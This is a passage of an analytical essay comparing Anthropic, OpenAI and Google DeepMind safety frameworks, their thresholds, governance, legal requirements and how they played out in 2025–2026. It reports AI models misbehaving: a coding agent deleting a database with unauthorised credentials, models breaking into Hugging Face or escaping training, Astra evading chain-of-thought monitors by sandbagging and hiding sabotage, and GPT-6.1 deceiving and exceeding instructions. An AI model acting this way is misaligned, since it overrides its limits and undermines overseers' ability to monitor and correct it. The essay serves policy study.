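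Anthropic's clause depends on facts about other companies, which those companies have good reason to hide. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the scenario applies. If it cannot tell, the condition is not met and it has no duty to delay. A companion clause covers the opposite situation, in which every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic would then match or exceed their precautions and delay if necessary. In the intermediate case, a close race with at least one careless rival, Anthropic promises no delay, although it would "strongly consider" pausing. The policy is therefore least specific about the case in which a trigger would be most useful, because the temptation to cut corners is greatest in a close race.

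Neither clause starts a time limit, as the discovery of a broken cooling train does at a nuclear plant. Anthropic does set a time limit for publication. It must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. An outsider who knew the date of the determination could easily check whether Anthropic met the deadline. However, the rule requires only publication, and the company can keep using the model in the meantime.

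### Thresholds with numbers in them

"Highly capable" has a more exact definition than most terms. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also qualifies if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

Anthropic takes dramatic acceleration to mean twice the normal rate of progress. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help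 from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase.

The July 2026 revision clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. The company's reason is that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, not a level trend. Anthropic also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition twice within five months.

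OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement also has a numerical test, which is a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. If it waited for that evidence, OpenAI would halt only after months of the acceleration that the halt was supposed to prevent. The alternative test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could be met earlier, but it is much harder to judge whether a model meets it.

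For ordinary testing, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance on automated tests. When a model scores above a threshold, the company makes a "holistic judgment" based on everything it knows, including doubts about the test, rather than treating the score as decisive. This is reasonable because a model can score above the threshold on a badly designed test without being dangerous. But the company makes this judgment after it knows the score, when the people deciding can also see what it would lose if they conclude that the model is dangerous.

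OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This would make a good default action, but OpenAI says it has done so "out of an abundance of caution", which leaves it free to act differently next time.

### Who decides, and who can overrule

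Anthropic gives most of the authority to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy. Both must approve the Risk Report that the company publishes on its models every three to six months. They also make the "ultimate determination" about any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, receive the report afterwards.

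The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the dangers other developers already create. Requiring extra approval here is sensible because a company can almost always tell itself that its rivals would do the same thing anyway.

The officer also interprets the policy and receives complaints that someone has broken it, which is a lot of power for one role. Anthropic partly offsets this by letting staff complain anonymously, or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, it must go to at least one board member. The board receives a quarterly account of all such complaints, whether or not the company found them justified.

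At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. It can decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

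The board is therefore the only check on OpenAI's leadership that leadership does not appoint. It can act only on what it learns, and the framework never requires it to approve a release. Anthropic's framework does require board approval in one case, under its rule on marginal risk.

The February 2025 version of Google's framework named three councils as examples of bodies that might review and approve a response when a model neared a critical level: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Because these were examples, readers could not tell which council had to agree or what would happen if two disagreed. The default was sound, however. A model that had reached a critical level could go on general release only after a governance body found its safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) adequate,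 so an undecided council would have blocked the release.

OpenAI's framework has an explicit waiver that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Public acknowledgement, which NASA's waivers of the shuttle launch constraint did not require, is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can see whether it has happened.

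Anthropic's policy has no waiver of this kind, but the company can change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, though it does not need the trust's consent. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the edits after the first of these versions were small, and some tightened the rules. For example, one gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Still, because Anthropic can revise the policy every month or so, the policy constrains the company less than the wording of any single version suggests.

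### What happens to the framework after an incident

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's two frameworks require the company to make revisions after an incident. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and promises to update it as the company learns. Its Risk Reports must describe noteworthy cases in which its precautions departed from what it had previously described, so a safeguard failure should at least be made public within a few months. If staff report a breach of the policy and Anthropic confirms it, the company must take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", which could mean a new rule, a reprimand or a better checklist.

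OpenAI's framework has a clause that looks like an event trigger. If there is reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, the company will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The clause includes an observation and an action, but no deadline, no named owner and no rule about what the model may do in the meantime. In the hypothetical coding-agent case, the developer could have complied by opening a review on the second day and still not have finished it when the agent deleted the database on the tenth.

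OpenAI's legal framework goes further into incidents. The company maintains a response plan for finding, grading and investigating them, including their root causes, and it promises longer-term fixes. It is less definite about writing down what it learned:

> we may also conduct a retrospective if needed

Google fixes the criteria for a review beforehand, and a company that can decide after each failure whether to hold one has not adopted that practice. Under the same document, OpenAI must update its report on a model if a serious incident undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. That duty applies to models under European law, and it does not require OpenAI to change the framework that governs all its models.

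Both companies rely on scheduled or voluntary revision instead. OpenAI reviews the *Preparedness Framework* at least once a year and will "potentially" update it. In 2025 it also wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, by August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might already have reached that level, and it was still working on the update.

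The clearest published example of a framework changing in response to a lapse came from Anthropic's own audit. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy:

| Shortfall | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Tests finished three days after the three-month limit | Extended the limit to six months |
| Staff replaced some autonomy tests without amending the policy | Clarified the wording |
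| Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability | Began tracking such gaps |
| One set of tests was not designed to establish the promised sixfold safety margin | Dropped the fixed margin |

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created much risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. Few companies publish such a list. But in two of the four cases, Anthropic responded to missing a requirement by relaxing it. That can be right, as it may be for the go-around limits, and a three-day delay for a better test is hardly alarming. However, a company loosening a bad rule would publish much the same explanation as one getting used to breaking a good rule. Readers could tell which was happening more easily if Anthropic had back-tested the old limit and shown how often it would have forced a rushed test.

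OpenAI's 2025 revision also gave less priority to safety drills, in favour of continuously testing its safeguards with simulated attacks. These tests may reveal more about whether a safeguard holds, but they do not let the people who would have to order a halt practise doing so, and rehearsal makes if-then plans work better.

### Counting and scoring the frameworks

These three clauses may not be typical. METR compared all twelve published frameworks by sorting passages under common headings. Besides capability thresholds, the headings include conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, the timing of tests, accountability and how the policy will change. Readers can easily see whether a company addresses a subject and in what words. But a count of the companies that address a subject would treat firm and evasive clauses as equal.

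The comparison is also partly out of date, because METR used Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, and both companies have since replaced them. Anthropic's change was large, since its version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes in the earlier versions.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the quality of companies' commitments as well as their presence. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score only 52%.

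Stelling and colleagues found that almost all the frameworks fail to specify capability thresholds for pausing development. OpenAI's instruction to halt at Critical looks like an exception, at least in form. The other widespread gaps were the lack of any numerical limit on acceptable risk and of any systematic search for unknown risks. Incident reviews can reveal risks that nobody had listed, which makes it odder that the frameworks are so loosely connected to them.

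The percentages depend on the choice of criteria. A company that wrote down a weak risk limit could score higher than a more careful company that wrote down none. Standards from aviation or nuclear power may also require estimates that nobody can yet make for AI. The scores are therefore better for finding common omissions than for ranking companies that are a few points apart.

Critics who read single documents reach similar conclusions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges version 2 clearer than its predecessor but objects that its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair about the safeguards, because OpenAI promises to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each one but picks the number itself, case by case, and readers of the framework cannot find out what it will be. The objection has less force against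 the halt clause, which states the action plainly but leaves it uncertain who decides that the condition is met. The complaint about internal tests that Anterola and colleagues made in their July 2026 comparison of thresholds also applies to the halt clause.

A coder also has to decide which sentences are commitments. Anthropic's main table lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends security roughly at level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of misuse. Coding the recommendation as a commitment would make the policy look much stricter than it is.

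Google DeepMind's April revision is easier to code on this point. It raised the company's security standard for misuse risks to what it calls level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The change covers three types of dangerous capability, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). A shared scale lets readers compare the two companies, which terms such as "proportionate" and "as needed" do not.

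### What coding a text cannot show

The go-around rule would score very highly under any of these methods, but a coder who had only the manuals would not know that pilots usually ignore it. AI developers publish no equivalent of airlines' flight data to show how often a condition was met and what someone did in response.

A framework's text also cannot show whether the people it depends on are still there. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework's wording is the same whichever account is right. A staff list and a budget would be better evidence than the text.

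Developers can also leave safeguards named in their frameworks switched off. OpenAI's framework lists an AI monitor that supervises agents' actions as one way to control a misaligned model. No such monitor was running on an unreleased OpenAI model when it broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The framework gives monitoring only as an example, so running the model without it may not have breached the framework.

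Records made at the time would fill some of these gaps. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, but the public sees only what the company chooses to release. Anthropic promises to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could establish whether the required people signed a Risk Report before a launch, but would not assess whether signing was the correct decision, because Anthropic limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

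### What the law now adds

According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act built on voluntary frameworks. The most important change in California was to make compliance mandatory. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 requires a large developer to implement and follow the framework it publishes and to review it at least once a year. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about keeping to it.

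This gives a trigger in a framework some of the force of a licence condition, but the developer still writes the trigger. The penalty is small for a company of this size, and a vague clause is hard to break. The law may even encourage vagueness, since a company is much more likely to be penalised for breaking a promise to halt within four hours than for breaking a promise of proportionate mitigation.

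Companies can also choose which document the law applies to. OpenAI states that its framework for SB 53 is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and that the *Preparedness Framework* describes its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its top level of cyber capability in nearly the same words as the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical threshold, but it omits the instruction to halt development. Instead, it says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently. On a plain reading, OpenAI's clearest written stopping rule is therefore outside the document that California can most directly enforce. Anthropic also uses a separate compliance framework for SB 53.

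The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, which sets deadlines in days for those reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

| Rules | Incident | First report due |
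|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

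California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The coding agent's deletion of a customer database would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived no one. Under the European code, the agent's use of credentials it had not been given might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer would have five days to report.

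These deadlines have the precision that the frameworks lack, but they require only a report. Signatories to the Code of Practice also agree to reassess their framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is no longer adequate. The code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents and near misses that suggest a model's risks are unacceptable, whether the model is the signatory's own or a similar one from another company.

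OpenAI's legal framework reflects this only loosely. It lists "other incidents affecting the industry" among the factors OpenAI's legal department considers in an assessment, after which OpenAI promises updates "as needed". OpenAI must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If an assessment leads to no change, the public sees nothing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company studied a failure and found its rules sound or never looked at it.

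## What developers did when capability thresholds were reached

By the end of September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had needed to act on a model at or near a threshold in their own frameworks. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards in May 2025, then withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026. OpenAI slowed its work on a model called Astra in August 2026, released it in September, and cancelled the release of its successor later that month. The companies made all of these decisions without a conclusive test result, and observers disagree about how much the written rules mattered.

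### Anthropic activates its level 3 safeguards

Anthropic's safeguards for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) were mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Once a model could give such people serious help, Anthropic had to have those safeguards in place or pause.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that any of its models had reached the capability threshold that required them. It explained why in February 2026. Its models passed most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long trial with real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and in February the company still did not know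 whether its models had crossed the threshold. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Anthropic therefore treated its uncertainty as a reason to apply the safeguards, much as Karnofsky had suggested in 2024 for cases where no practical test can clear a model. The policy also seems to have changed what staff did before the threshold was reached. To meet the ASL-3 standard, they built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on the policy and later joined the company, believes it would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a rule like this, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. Some other companies built similar classifiers, which could mean that they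 followed Anthropic's example or that Anthropic would have built its own even without the policy.

The activation is limited evidence for firm thresholds. The safeguards were ready and, by Anthropic's account, reasonably cheap, so the company never had to choose between its promise and a launch. The account omits who made the decision and when the doubts began, so readers can't tell from it how long the company took to act.

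### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

The old promise to pause had an exception that widened over time, according to a blog post for the research organisation GovAI in which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund give their own views. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and make the case to the US government for regulation.

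Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, about two and a half years after the first version. In it, the company removed the promise rather than invoking the exception.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but a company that is unsure whether its model has crossed one will struggle to persuade others. Governments had moved slowly and had turned their attention to competitiveness. One company alone might also be unable to achieve the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes RAND's highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

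Competition was the other main reason. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold because, as Williams and Freund explain, doing so would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. This is a serious problem for any trigger that burdens the people who measure whether it has been reached. But it supports having someone else do the measuring at least as strongly as it supports removing the consequence.

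Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an independent reviewer to examine any Risk Report on a "highly capable" model that the company has significantly redacted. No Anthropic model required this review when the policy came out, but the company had begun pilots.

The new policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on and explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders to report flaws) have found together. An outsider with the data could check whether Anthropic had met this goal. Another goal is to launch "moonshot R&D" projects in information security, and almost any new project in that field would meet it. Neither goal comes with a stated consequence for a model if Anthropic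 falls short.

The removal of a capability threshold is less prominent than the lost pause but may matter as much. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to write an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 drops that threshold, which a developer would presumably reach first, and keeps only a higher one, at which AI compresses two years of progress into one.

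Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a comparable cost. No pause had been required when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, so nobody can know whether it would have honored that promise.

### The wording of OpenAI's Critical threshold

The first of the two alternative conditions in OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks is ambiguous. It requires working exploits of unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. This could mean that the model must exploit flaws at every severity level, including the most severe, or that flaws of any severity count. A model that could exploit only minor flaws in fifty such systems would meet the condition on the second reading but not on the first.

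The ambiguity affects OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6 Sol, which its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) of 9 July put at High, one level below Critical. OpenAI reported that in tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and "exploitation primitives", the building blocks of an attack. The company judged Sol better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out attacks from start to finish. The High rating is easy to defend if a Critical model must produce working exploits at every level of severity. If any working exploit is enough, the rating depends on whether a set of building blocks counts as one.

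The framework's wording had already caused a public dispute in February, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards against rogue behaviour that a High rating seemed to require (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the group had misread it. According to OpenAI, the extra safeguards applied only to a model that could also work on its own for long periods. That may well be what the drafters intended, but OpenAI should have clarified the rule earlier, rather than in the safety report for the model that the clarification excused.

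### OpenAI slows down, then releases Astra

After a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

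| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused some training and other work after one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
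| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this pause as a response to the break-in, although in August OpenAI gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The capability threshold more clearly explains why OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and paused Astra work that fell short of the new security rules.

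OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at the company, said in mid-August that it was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web. OpenAI's competitors did not join the pause. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported, although both companies signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development.

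By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen the answers in training, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

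OpenAI read the written condition cautiously. It could have argued that Astra fell short, because a browser, its underlying engine and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems. The announcement does not name who made the decision, but under the framework it belonged to OpenAI's leadership.

OpenAI took the framework's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" Astra's risks to mean protecting against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something on its own. Much of its evidence compares Astra with Sol. In a test that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Another test gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in 56% of the time, and Astra never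 did.

The comparison shows that Astra is safer than Sol in these respects, but not that it is safe enough, because the framework doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI has other layers of protection behind the model's own refusals. One safeguard, the monitoring of a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts), had also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that when testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but the finding makes clean results in the other tests a little less reassuring.

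OpenAI hardly used the framework's instruction to halt development at Critical. In August, it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, and some training continued under stricter controls. In September, it declared Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, found the safeguards good enough. The large training run had restarted four days earlier. OpenAI declined to give a release date on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and released the model two days later, initially restricting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group.

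Acting three and a half weeks before the formal designation was better than waiting for it. But if a company designates a model Critical only once it has decided that the safeguards suffice, the designation can never stop anything. A deadline for ruling the capability in or out would have prevented this, as would a rule that "cannot rule out" counts as Critical for every purpose.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

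On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. That improvement would have made both faults more dangerous, because a model that works alone for longer has more time to exceed its instructions before anyone notices.

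The thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern what a model can do, while these tests concerned how it tends to behave. By then, OpenAI did have a relevant rule. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process", which a model has to pass before staff can use it internally. This has the form of a trigger with a good default action, which is to withhold the model. But the overview gives no pass mark, and it is unclear whether this was "the bar" that GPT-6.1 missed.

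Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not be the one to make that decision. The decision shows that a company can give up a valuable product for safety reasons even when no published threshold forces it to. It shows much less about how reliable the company's judgment is, because outsiders hear about the model it stopped but not about the close calls it released.

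### Were the old rules promises?

Karnofsky opposes rigid commitments because he thinks nobody knew enough in 2023 to write good ones. He argues that the less confident a company is in a rule, the more likely the rule is to lead it to the wrong action, or to a huge sacrifice for a small gain in safety. His main example is the level above ASL-3, which staff generally understood to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or cutting back so severely that the effect would be similar, and he did not think Anthropic should do that alone. He concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and the roadmap follows that principle.

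Mowshowitz answers that people relied on the old rules. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that the lines would never move. Mowshowitz thinks a plain reading of the original exchange favours Habryka. He adds that Anthropic gained support and staff from people who believed the stronger version.

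The policy always explicitly allowed Anthropic to revise it. That defends the company against the charge of breaking its own rules, but less well against the charge of letting people believe something it knew to be doubtful. Williams and Freund similarly find that many people took the pause commitment to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

The two sides are closer on what Anthropic should have done in February. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks abandoning it was right, although he thinks Anthropic should, for other reasons, stop building larger models. Mowshowitz would much rather the company announce a change in advance than quietly edit the policy just before a release. Their complaint is that when a company breaks a promise, even for good reasons, others should trust its next promise less.

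Sam Bowman of Anthropic described the revision as an attempt to learn which firm commitments have the most leverage in a less promising political environment. Habryka replied that a company cannot learn this by making firm commitments, because a commitment it is experimenting with isn't firm. A company could still make commitments that are firm for a limited time. If any loosening of a rule took effect only six months after the change was published, Anthropic could keep learning but could not relax a rule for a model it was about to release.

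Williams and Freund first disliked version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also value the Risk Reports, which give the company's reasons for going ahead and cover some models used only internally. But they worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency, and that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework". They suggest firmer promises that would place little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before the release of models above a certain capability.

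Anthropic cites the ASL-3 safeguards as proof that a public target can push a company to do hard work, and says the roadmap will create the same pressure. But ASL-3 was a requirement for launching models, with a pause as the penalty for not meeting it, while the roadmap is a list of goals with no such penalty. The success of ASL-3 is therefore better evidence for the kind of rule Anthropic dropped than for the kind that replaced it. Karnofsky can fairly reply that the ASL-3 requirement worked because it was achievable, and that the next one was not.

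The Astra case does not fully support either critics or defenders of flexible rules. Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Six months later OpenAI slowed down, citing its framework, while its rivals carried on. It is debatable whether the delay was significant, since the model was on sale within a month. Critics can point out that OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and defenders can say that the company's judgment worked tolerably well.

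GPT-6.1 Astra is the case that best fits the flexible view, because OpenAI withheld a release without citing a public promise. It does little to settle Habryka and Mowshowitz's doubts about whether a company will stop when stopping is very expensive, since OpenAI already had another Astra model on the market.

None of these cases involved a long pause while competitors pulled ahead, which is what the dispute is about. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to keep going in that situation almost regardless of the risk. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time and loses something important by doing so.

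### Retroactive if-then commitments

Some critics of the current frameworks think the problem began earlier, when developers made no commitments about behaviour that once seemed alarming. One proposal is for "retroactive" if-then commitments, under which a developer would act as though it had written sensible rules several years ago and do what they would have required. In the proposal's example, someone writing in 2020 might have said that developers should pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done both, or come close, so under the proposal developers should pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are warranted and the developers have put them in place. A borderline case would count as crossing the line, because the point is to stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

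The proposal is a reasonable response to the process at NASA that Vaughan described, in which each accepted fault became the standard for judging the next. Someone in 2020 might well have been shocked if a company had tested its model for lying, found that it sometimes lied, and released it along with the percentage of tests in which it lied.

However, nobody can reliably say what they would have written in 2020. The students in Fischhoff's experiment could not set aside what they knew about how a war between the British and the Gurkhas ended. A critic who knows how models turned out will have the same difficulty, and will tend to remember the warnings that came true and forget those that now look harmless or odd. Developers could reject any retroactive rule for this reason, and they would often be right.

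An outside group could avoid this problem by using old documents. Anthropic's September 2023 policy, including its thresholds and its promise to pause, is still available. The group could apply that policy to the models of 2026 and publish what it would have required. The results wouldn't be binding, but they would show how much the rules have changed and which of the old limits would have stopped models that did no harm.

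### Thresholds shared by all developers

If competition deters a company from pausing alone, the obvious remedy is to hold every company to the same thresholds. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to press harder for regulation. OpenAI called for common rules several times in the autumn of 2026. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed coordinated national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports. A week later, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would reverse the usual default by stopping training unless someone made the case for continuing. OpenAI offered only initial guidelines for what the documentation should contain.

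Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the fullest proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September because an agent had broken out of its training environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that this is why they want shared rules.

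One proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance scores 10, and a perfect predictor scores 1. Perplexity is more precise than terms like "highly capable" or "many" systems, and a regulator could calculate it if every company ran its models on the same hidden text and counted words in the same way.

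But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused in the summer, can make a model much better at carrying out attacks without making it better at prediction. A limit based only on perplexity could miss much of the progress that had worried the company.

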